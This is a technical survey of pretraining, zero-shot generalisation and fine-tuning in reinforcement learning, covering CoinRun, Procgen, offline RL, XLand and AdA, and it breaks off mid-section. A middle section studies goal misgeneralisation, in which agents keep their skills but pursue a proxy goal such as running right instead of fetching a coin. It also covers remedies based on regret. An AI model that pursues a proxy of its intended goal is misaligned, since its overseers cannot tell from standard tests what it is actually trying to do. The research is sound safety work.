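# Zero-shot generalisation and fine-tuning of pretrained decision-making models: which foundation-model ideas transfer to reinforcement learning

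## Pretraining, zero-shot generalisation and fine-tuning in decision-making

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then put to many uses. Language models, the most familiar examples, can translate or write code from a request alone, from a request with a few worked examples, or after a little further training. For some years researchers have tried to take the same approach with decision-making models, which choose actions in a game, a simulator, a robot or a piece of software. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already sorted such work into pretraining by acting without reward, pretraining on recorded behaviour, and "generalist" agents that handle many tasks at once. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the hope that an agent with broad prior knowledge will explore more sensibly and need fewer trials than one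 that starts from nothing.

Whether that hope is justified depends on which part of the foundation-model approach we mean and what counts as a new task. Understanding both requires some background in how agents learn.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network.

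Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a small example in which an agent moves up or down a column of five squares. The agent starts on one of the three inner squares, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The agent's aim is to maximise its discounted return, the sum of future rewards with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

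G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, moving down from the square just above the goal gives a return of 1. The middle square is two moves from the goal, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the return from the highest inner square is 0.81. These figures are the value function of the best policy, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state onwards. A Q-function gives the same information for each pair of state and action. In the middle square, moving down is worth 0.9, while moving up is worth only 0.729 because the agent then has to come back. An agent with the right Q-function needs no further plan, since it can take the action with the highest value. If γ were 1, moving up or down from the middle square would be worth the same, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

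In any interesting task, nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the agent has to estimate them from experience. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers that experience itself by acting, updating its policy, and acting again with the new one. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour and the resulting rewards, and cannot try anything until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the offline setting as a way to turn large existing datasets into policies where live practice would be expensive or dangerous.

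Imitation learning also uses a fixed record, but it ignores reward and trains the policy to predict the recorded actions. Suppose the record for the column contains one walk from the top inner square to the middle and back up again, and another from the middle down to the goal. An imitator learns to go either up or down from the middle, because the record contains both moves. An offline reinforcement learner can join the first half of the first walk to the second walk and go straight down. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls this stitching, and notes that offline learning reduces to imitation when the recorded behaviour is already optimal. To stitch, the learner must estimate the value of choices that the record barely covers. *RENEW* (2026) explains that errors in those regions compound because the agent cannot collect data to correct them.

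### A bundle of separate ideas

The foundation-model approach combines several ideas that have succeeded together in language modelling. A policy could benefit from some and not others, so each needs to be tested separately.

- Broad data: train on many tasks before the task of interest is known. If this helps, a wider mix of training tasks should raise performance on held-out tasks even when the total amount of training stays the same.
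- Scale: use a larger network and more data, and see whether performance on held-out tasks keeps rising.
- One shared architecture: let a single network handle camera images, joint angles and button presses. The natural rival is a set of specialists, one per task.
- A prompt that specifies the task, such as a sentence, a picture of the goal, a demonstration or a reward function. Changing only the prompt should change the behaviour to match.
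- Adaptation within the context: the model's tenth attempt at a new task should beat its first, with the weights fixed and only the record of earlier attempts in its input.
- Cheap fine-tuning: a little further training on the target task should achieve what would otherwise take a great deal.
- A second training stage using reward. Developers of chat models first train them to predict text and then train them again on a reward signal. For a policy, the comparison is between its performance before and after that second stage.

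### Why text is the easier case

In reinforcement learning, every sample of experience depends on the policy that collected it, as Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) state formally in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. A language model's text corpus, by contrast, stays the same whatever the model predicts. A driving policy that has copied a careful driver almost perfectly may still drift towards the verge, where it encounters views that the careful driver never recorded. More data from careful drivers does little to solve this problem.

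Another difficulty is that many tasks give no reward until the agent happens to succeed, whereas every word of a text gives a language model something to learn from. Until it succeeds, the agent must explore, and no amount of pretraining removes that need unless it improves the exploration. This holds even for models designed to work with any reward function. Bagot (2026) observes in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that such models are usually tested with a dataset of states already labelled with rewards, so they do not have to find the rewards themselves.

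Records of action, such as motor commands, are also much scarcer than text, which people have produced in enormous quantities for their own purposes. The records that do exist tend to come from a controller already doing one job, which is why Jeen treats small, uniform datasets as the norm in practice. Reward labels are often missing too. *RENEW* cites robotics, driving and healthcare as fields with plenty of recorded interaction but little money for annotating it.

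One response is to generate the data synthetically. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, argue that pretraining needs a source of examples that is easy to sample, broad enough to cover the eventual use and structured enough to teach something, and that reinforcement learning has lacked one. They generated random environments with two to a few dozen states, solved each one exactly, and trained a network to recover the best policy from noisy exploration statistics. On a five-by-five grid world absent from training, the network needed a median of 6 episodes to converge. Standard Q-learning needed 1,205, and UCB-VI, a stronger algorithm that builds a model of the environment, needed 53. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes, the figures were 27, 1,014 and 46 respectively. So broad synthetic data can teach a network something general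 about decision-making, but these are toy problems with few states, and Zighem and Vie expect trouble moving from about 50 states to about 500.

Their network takes a fixed-size table of statistics as input, so its input doesn't grow with the number of past episodes, whereas the input to most in-context methods does. A raw record of N episodes of H steps takes on the order of N × H entries, and the computation for attention in a standard transformer grows with the square of that length. Ten times as many past episodes therefore require roughly a hundred times as much computation for attention.

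Finally, decision-making tasks have no common vocabulary of actions. All English text draws on the same words, but a game controller, a mouse and a seven-joint arm have little in common. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal framework in which the starting state, dynamics, reward and observations may all differ between training and testing, but the set of actions stays fixed.

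### What "zero-shot" can mean

A policy generalises zero-shot when it handles something it did not encounter in training, without updating its weights, practising or seeing a demonstration. This definition does not specify what has to be new, and claims of zero-shot generalisation in this field vary widely in strength.

| What is new | What usually stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A level | Rules, controls and goal | A new maze in a familiar maze game |
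| A reward function | The environment and its dynamics | A thermostat trained to hold 22°C must now hold 18°C |
| An instruction | The robot and its surroundings | "Put the cup in the drawer" after training on shelves |
| A robot | The task | Folding a shirt with a different pair of arms |
| A whole environment | Perhaps only the format of inputs and outputs | A game that was not in the training data |

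The thermostat example comes from Jeen, who contrasts it with moving the same controller, at the same setting, from a house to an office, which changes the physics but not the goal. Jeen calls both cases "zero-shot reinforcement learning". Bagot uses the term only for new reward functions. The rest of this report uses Bagot's narrower sense, which fits methods such as Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, whose policies take a reward function as their prompt.

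A robot that follows an instruction it has never received may be making a movement it has practised hundreds of times, in which case it has generalised in language but not in control. For new environments, the broader the pretraining data, the harder it is to be sure that it included nothing similar.

Kirk and colleagues forbid any training in the test environment and any data from it beforehand, but they allow a policy with memory to adjust to what it observes within a single episode. Improvement across repeated attempts falls outside their definition and belongs under in-context adaptation.

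Tests within one row of the table can still differ in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues separate test situations drawn from the same distribution as the training ones from those drawn from a different distribution. Their example is a simulator in which friction and gravity can vary. During training, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is inside the training range. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has only met separately. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is outside both ranges, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning method to pass it. They think success there will take something extra, such as knowledge carried over from related environments, which pretraining is supposed to supply.

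### How to check a claim

Testing generalisation requires, at minimum, a held-out split, in which some levels, tasks or robots are kept out of training and used only for testing. In the standard version for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. The choice of split matters a good deal, because if an agent trains on all but a handful of levels, the test detects little besides memorisation. A random seed determines each Procgen level, so researchers can vary the number of training levels but cannot easily test whether an agent copes with a specific change, such as longer levels. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, but a small gap does not show that a policy performs well, since a policy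 that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

Raw scores mean little across games, so researchers normalise them:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Suppose a random policy scores 20 points in a game, a human scores 120 and the agent scores 95. The normalised score is (95 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 0.75, or 75% of human level. Dividing 95 by 120 would give 79%, but that credits the agent with the 20 points a random policy also scores. The reference may be a human, an expert policy or the best possible play, so the same percentage can represent different levels of performance in different papers.

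Averaging normalised scores across games can also mislead. An agent that scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 on four games has a mean of 2.4, which suggests more than twice human level even though the agent is far below human level on three of them. Murphy's overview recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and gives 0.25. Hoppmann and Scholz go further and argue that rescaling does not make rewards comparable when the tasks reward quite different things. They prefer to look at each task separately.

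The baseline for fine-tuning is training from scratch, and there are two fair ways to compare them. The first gives the pretrained policy and a randomly initialised one the same amount of experience on the target task, which shows whether an existing pretrained model is worth using. This comparison ignores the resources used in pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who has downloaded the model but not for someone deciding whether to build it.

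A comparison at equal total compute includes the compute used for pretraining and allows the policy trained from scratch the same total. If pretraining takes P units of compute, fine-tuning takes F per task and reaching the same performance from scratch takes S per task, then pretraining saves compute overall once the number of tasks exceeds P / (S − F). With P at 1,000 units, F at 10 and S at 60, that takes more than 20 tasks. A laboratory with only one task would do better to train from scratch, even though fine-tuning alone takes a sixth of the compute.

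Pretraining can also fail to beat training from scratch. Jeen pretrained several models on a small dataset of random behaviour, then fine-tuned them on a larger and better one. After 250,000 training steps, they did no better than models trained from scratch on the better dataset. Random behaviour in a narrow domain is a poor substitute for broad pretraining data, so this result is weak evidence about large models.

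When pretraining helps, it may be unclear which pretrained part is responsible. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) tests the effect of pretraining the Q-function on six robot-manipulation tasks, such as picking up a can or fitting a tool onto a square peg. Every run began with the same pretrained policy, but some runs had a pretrained Q-function and others had a random one. The pretrained Q-function gave no advantage during online fine-tuning. Because every run used a pretrained policy, this result is not evidence against pretraining policies.

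## CoinRun and Procgen: how many training levels an agent needs, and which goal it learns

In 2018, researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same environments, so an agent that had memorised a route could score as well as one that had learned to play. The most popular benchmarks did not even test agents on new levels of a familiar game, one of the mildest tests of generalisation.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a game that lets experimenters separate training levels from test levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin gives a reward. A program builds each level from a random seed, a method called procedural generation. It picks one of three difficulty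 settings, then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an experimenter can train an agent on exactly N levels and still have a practically endless supply for testing.

### Training on N levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on nine sets of levels, eight containing between 100 and 16,000 levels and one unlimited. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm, then played unseen levels with its weights fixed. The team ran the experiment five times with each of two image-processing networks, a small three-layer one and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

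| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

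When trained on 100 levels, both the small network and the deeper one solved nearly all of their training levels but only two-thirds of unseen levels, a generalisation gap of 33 percentage points. Training on 4,000 levels cut the deeper network's gap to under 2 points. The small network needed 16,000 levels to do the same, and about a third of the reduction in its gap came from doing worse on the training levels.

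The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a second test, agents with memory navigated random mazes while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around them. After training on 16,000 mazes they still had a gap of nearly 12 points, and the gap fell below 1 point only with 64,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also improved generalisation without adding levels. Using a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, they tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking random patches of the image, and each raised the score on unseen levels. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them.

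### Sixteen games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games, including CoinRun. All sixteen use the same 15 actions and the same small colour images. Agents trained on a few hundred levels overfitted in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the *training* score too, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. The team attributes this to an implicit curriculum formed by a large set of levels, from which an agent can learn skills that carry over even between training levels.

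Other agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Making the IMPALA network four times as wide, which gives it about sixteen times as many parameters, also improved performance on unseen levels. The small network from the Atari work almost completely failed to train. These results support the idea that scale helps, though the range of network sizes was tiny by the standards of language models.

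The usual Procgen protocols allow training on 500 hard levels or 200 easy ones. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalisation only begins to appear around that number. A Procgen score therefore measures how well a method generalises from too few levels. For anyone who can generate more levels, training on them is an easier way to raise the score than improving the method.

Researchers still use these protocols to test new training methods. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the protocol with 500 hard levels and reports that penalising complex policies improved generalisation in all four games tested. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the one with 200 easy levels.

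Procgen scores are hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight of the games and measured random play on the same levels. In Heist, the trained agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve their score on unseen levels.

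Scores also depend on how an agent chooses actions from its policy's probabilities. In Miner, agents that sampled each action from those probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels, about five times the random player's 1.17. The same networks scored 0.60, worse than random play, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven tested on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for agents of this type, but nine never made the choice explicitly. Most of Keshari's agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best methods can achieve. Comparing agents with random play takes little effort, and I see no good reason to omit it.

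### Learning from recordings of play

All these agents learned by playing, but foundation models learn mostly from recorded data, so it matters whether a policy trained on recordings copes equally well with new levels. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded a million steps of play per Procgen game by PPO agents that had finished training on 200 levels. They trained six kinds of policy on the recordings: one by plain imitation, two using transformers that take in a sequence of past steps, and three by offline reinforcement learning.

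Across the sixteen games, plain imitation did best of the six methods on both training and unseen levels, though none matched PPO, which had learned by playing. Offline reinforcement learning ought to have an advantage when the recordings contain mistakes, so the team mixed in play from agents half as good. Imitation still did better on unseen levels. Offline reinforcement learning matched or beat imitation in most games when trained and tested on a single level with the same kind of mixed data, but it did not cope well with two hundred levels.

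The results differ widely between games, which the average doesn't show. In StarPilot, the best offline method scored 22.9 on unseen levels and imitation scored 17.7, while in Miner imitation scored 7.9 and no other method scored above 2.3. In Heist, imitation fell from 7.8 on training levels to 2.4 on unseen ones, below the score of Keshari's random player. The two studies used different levels and code, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the imitator had learned to play Heist.

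Mediratta and colleagues then changed the amount and the variety of the data separately. They kept the recordings at a million steps and raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on unseen levels rose substantially, while training scores barely moved. When they instead kept 200 levels and recorded ten times as many steps, both scores rose slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

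This is good evidence for the value of broad data, because the total amount stayed fixed. However, the agents that supplied the recordings had trained on the larger sets of levels, so the more varied recordings may also have contained play that was easier to generalise from. The flat training scores are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

The reason offline reinforcement learning does so badly here is still unsettled. Most offline methods are deliberately pessimistic, assigning low values to actions the recordings do not cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose more pessimism as part of the solution in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the consistency of the pessimism matters more than the amount. They prove that, under strict assumptions, a policy can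 generalise perfectly however pessimistic its values are, as long as equivalent situations are treated equally. Milder pessimism that varies between equivalent situations can do worse.

Recordings tend to cover some situations better than others, which easily produces this inconsistency. The experiments used a simulated two-joint arm that had to generalise from four shoulder positions to a full circle of them. The biggest improvement came from an extra training term that pushed the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the same situation. This may not carry over to Procgen, where it is much less obvious which situations are equivalent.

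### The agent that runs past the coin

A high score on unseen CoinRun levels does not show which goal an agent has learned. The coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could solve every level either by looking for the coin or by running right and ignoring it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goal agents learn. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as the Procgen results suggest an agent needs, with the coin in its usual place. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

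Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent running right will sometimes bump into the coin, so they also measured how often it would touch an invisible one. The trained agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline predicts, so they may be slightly attracted to it. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a simple baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

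In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. PPO also trains a critic, a second network output that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible.

The team then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and changing more helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in a test level.

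We can't assume that 2% is enough in other environments. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Why held-out levels miss it

Suppose one policy always heads for the coin and another always heads right, and both avoid obstacles equally well. On any level with the coin at the end, they take the same route and get the same reward. The standard test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the two policies have equal training scores and equal test scores, and both have a generalisation gap of zero. Testing on more of these levels would measure their scores more precisely but would not tell the policies apart.

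*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. To tell the goals apart, a tester needs levels that break the correlation between them, and so must first suspect that the correlation exists. This is easy with a coin at the end of a corridor, but a large body of pretraining data may contain thousands of such correlations that nobody has thought of.

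### Choosing levels by regret

One proposed remedy does not require anyone to identify the misleading correlation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, select training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return

If a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese but always runs to the corner, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, its average return is at most 0.01 below perfect. Training is never exact, so a shortfall that small may go uncorrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can count as successfully trained if training only gets within ε of the best average return and the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than ε.

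In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mazes, looking for those with the highest regret. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Training aims to minimise the worst regret the adversary can find. A second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the best possible on *this* objective is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels from the same space.

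In practice the adversary is only approximate. The team compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with two existing methods. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits the stored levels. The team ran the tests in three small grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues.

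- With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had it elsewhere. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- With the cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training already succeeded at about 1%.
- In a game of collecting keys to open chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience.

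The difficulty lies in estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. In practice, the estimate uses the best return the agent has ever achieved on each level instead. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely does well by luck, so its best return is low and the estimated regret is too small. When a program that solves each level supplied the true best return, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Such a program is easy to write for a grid maze, but I would not expect to have one for a robot in a kitchen.

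The generator or the edits must also be able to produce levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Someone training from a fixed set of recordings can give more weight to unusual levels but cannot create missing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether selecting levels by learnability, the rule used in Kinetix, prevents this failure.

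### Goals that survive further training

When an agent is pretrained and then fine-tuned, the two stages may reward different goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in small mazes, then fine-tuned copies of them on other objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

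The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairings, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. I take this as a warning against guessing in advance which feature an agent will learn to follow.

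After fine-tuning, agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second stage had never rewarded. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the second object's other feature much less. In that case, reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. These were toy agents trained for 3 million steps per stage, and large pretrained policies may behave differently.

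## XLand and AdA: agents trained on generated 3D games

Procgen generates new levels for each game but never changes the game's goal. DeepMind's XLand simulator generates the goals as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand on about 700,000 games and tested on games they had never played. In 2023, another DeepMind team used an extended XLand to train AdA, an agent that improves over several attempts at a new task while its weights stay fixed.

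### How XLand makes a task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is a 3D landscape of platforms and ramps with movable objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. A player sees the world through a first-person camera and can carry objects. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or another player for three seconds.

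The game gives each player a goal made from simple conditions, such as holding a purple cube or being near a yellow sphere. Several conditions joined by "and" form an option, and several options joined by "or" form a goal. The player earns 1 point for every step on which all the conditions in at least one option are true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no player can score more than 900. In hide and seek, each goal has a single condition. The seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must stay out of the opponent's sight.

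The agent receives its own goal as an input, so the goal works as a prompt. The agent doesn't receive the reward or the other players' goals. A CoinRun agent, by contrast, had to learn its goal from reward during training and could learn the wrong one.

A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and the available conditions allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. These counts come from recombining a small set of parts, so they are a poor guide to how much the tasks differ.

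### Choosing the training tasks

Most random XLand tasks teach an agent little, because it either solves them already or never reaches the reward. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the agent and a random policy each play every candidate task ten times. They used a task for training only if the random policy did badly and the agent reliably beat that policy but rarely scored very high.

The right thresholds for this test change as the agent improves, so the team trained several agents at once with different thresholds and periodically replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. The best agent then became the teacher for a new generation, whose members began by learning to match its actions, a technique called distillation. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for reaching their goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to interact with their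 surroundings. The final agent came from the fifth generation.

In one experiment with later-generation agents, removing task selection cut performance by about 65%. Early agents trained without either task selection or the modified reward learned nothing useful. They had the same enormous range of tasks available, so broad data alone did not produce a capable agent here.

### Zero-shot results

The main test set had 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each played with seven co-player policies, for 11,746 tasks in total. The training generator rejected any task that overlapped with this set. The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept these out of training too. Some contained situations that the generator could rarely or never produce.

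The final agent earned a reward on at least one of 900 steps in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found them impossible even for a human, usually because they required an unwilling opponent to pick something up or stand somewhere. By a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score on about 90% of the test games. The reference was the best mixture of the team's own trained agents, so this doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play. On the hand-written tasks, it averaged 585 points out of a possible 900.

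In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a platform with no ramp, although training worlds always had ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place and climbed up. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two, but those two were not near each other. It shuffled them for about 50 seconds until the arrangement was right, then stopped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that experimenting with objects may be a general fallback when the agent has no better plan. These are selected episodes, so we can't infer from them how often the fallback works.

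The agent never scored a point on some of the other hand-written tasks:

- When the target object lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out. It needed to build a ramp, but no training world contained a pit without an exit.
- It could sometimes improvise one ramp, but it failed tasks that required several.
- In one task, the other player followed the agent around, and the agent earned reward if that player stood on a particular floor. The agent never discovered that it could lead the other player there.

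### Half an hour of fine-tuning

Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent separately on some of the hand-written tasks, for 100 million steps each. This took about 30 minutes per task and used neither task selection nor a population of agents. For comparison, they trained new agents from random weights for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 points |
|---|---|
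| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Pretrained, zero-shot | 39% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 77% |

Agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most of the tasks. Fine-tuning improved every score, and the agent learned to lead the player following it to the right floor.

The team reports an average gain of 340% over zero-shot performance, but the average score only about doubled. The 340% is probably an average of each task's percentage gain, which gives great weight to tasks with low starting scores. For example, if one task rises from 50 points to 500 and another from 600 to 750, the gains are 900% and 25%, which average about 460%, but the total score rises by only 92%.

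This comparison at equal experience is a very hard test for the agents trained from scratch, because even with the team's full method, new agents needed 16 billion steps to earn some reward in 84% of a broad set of test tasks, 160 times as many as fine-tuning allowed. The result is still good evidence that pretraining helps with exploration.

### Learning how to learn

The XLand agent could experiment within an episode, but it started the next one with no memory of what it had found. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) offers a way around this limit by using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that behaves like a fast learning algorithm.

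During training, the agent makes several attempts at each task. Its recurrent network has an internal state that changes with every input, carries over between attempts and resets only when the task changes. The inputs include the previous action and its reward, so the network can keep track of what has worked. Training maximises the total reward over all the attempts, so a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if the agent learns something from it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and any learning on a new task happens in the internal state. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

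Duan and colleagues first tested the idea on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 78.7 payouts on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a mathematically derived strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the slow training algorithm.

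Hoppmann and Scholz contrast RL² with MAML, the other main starting point for modern meta-learning. MAML trains initial weights that a few fine-tuning steps can adapt to a new task, whereas RL² needs no weight updates on the new task.

Two Doors, one of AdA's later test tasks, shows why this differs from having a good fixed policy. The goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one per attempt. Suppose either side is equally likely and the object stays put for five attempts. A policy with no memory of earlier attempts can expect 2.5 successes. An agent that remembers will succeed on the first attempt half the time and on the other four every time, for an expected 4.5 successes. More training cannot close this gap, because the agent has no information about where the object is until it has looked.

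### How AdA trains

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) applied the RL² idea to XLand on a much larger scale. It calls each attempt at a task a trial and the whole series an episode, while Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

The team first gave XLand changeable rules. A rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube disappear when they come close together and put a purple cube in their place. The generator built chains of one to four such rules that led to the goal object. It then added irrelevant objects and dead-end rules that could destroy something the player needed. It also hid some or all of the information about the rules, so the player often had to discover them by experiment. Each training episode had one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The agent kept its memory when the world reset after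 each trial.

AdA's memory is a transformer that stores a record of recent steps. The standard version keeps 300 past entries in each of six layers. Because each layer's entries summarise earlier ones, AdA can in principle use information from up to 1,800 steps back, enough to cover six of the longest trials. A recurrent network of the same overall size adapted much less well, but adding an attention mechanism to it recovered most of the difference. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input.

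AdA's automatic curriculum is a version of prioritised level replay, the regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested. To estimate regret, the team used the error in the agent's predictions of future reward. They counted only errors from the last trial, since large errors are normal while an agent is still exploring. The curriculum clearly beat choosing tasks at random. It also beat a simpler filter like the one from 2021, especially when the agent had many trials.

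Distillation was essential for large networks. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA learned partly by matching the action probabilities of a smaller teacher that had already been trained. A transformer with 265 million parameters did clearly better than one with 23 million when distillation was used, but worse without it. Distillation also helped when the student was the same size as the teacher, even after counting the teacher's experience. The team suspects that networks pick up bad internal representations early in training and that a fresh student avoids them.

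All of AdA's experience came from its own play. Algorithm Distillation and Vintix II, by contrast, learn to adapt from fixed datasets.

### One task, trial by trial

Bauer and colleagues illustrate AdA's behaviour with a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The goal is to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects come together, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape has drops that the player cannot climb back up, so mistakes also waste time.

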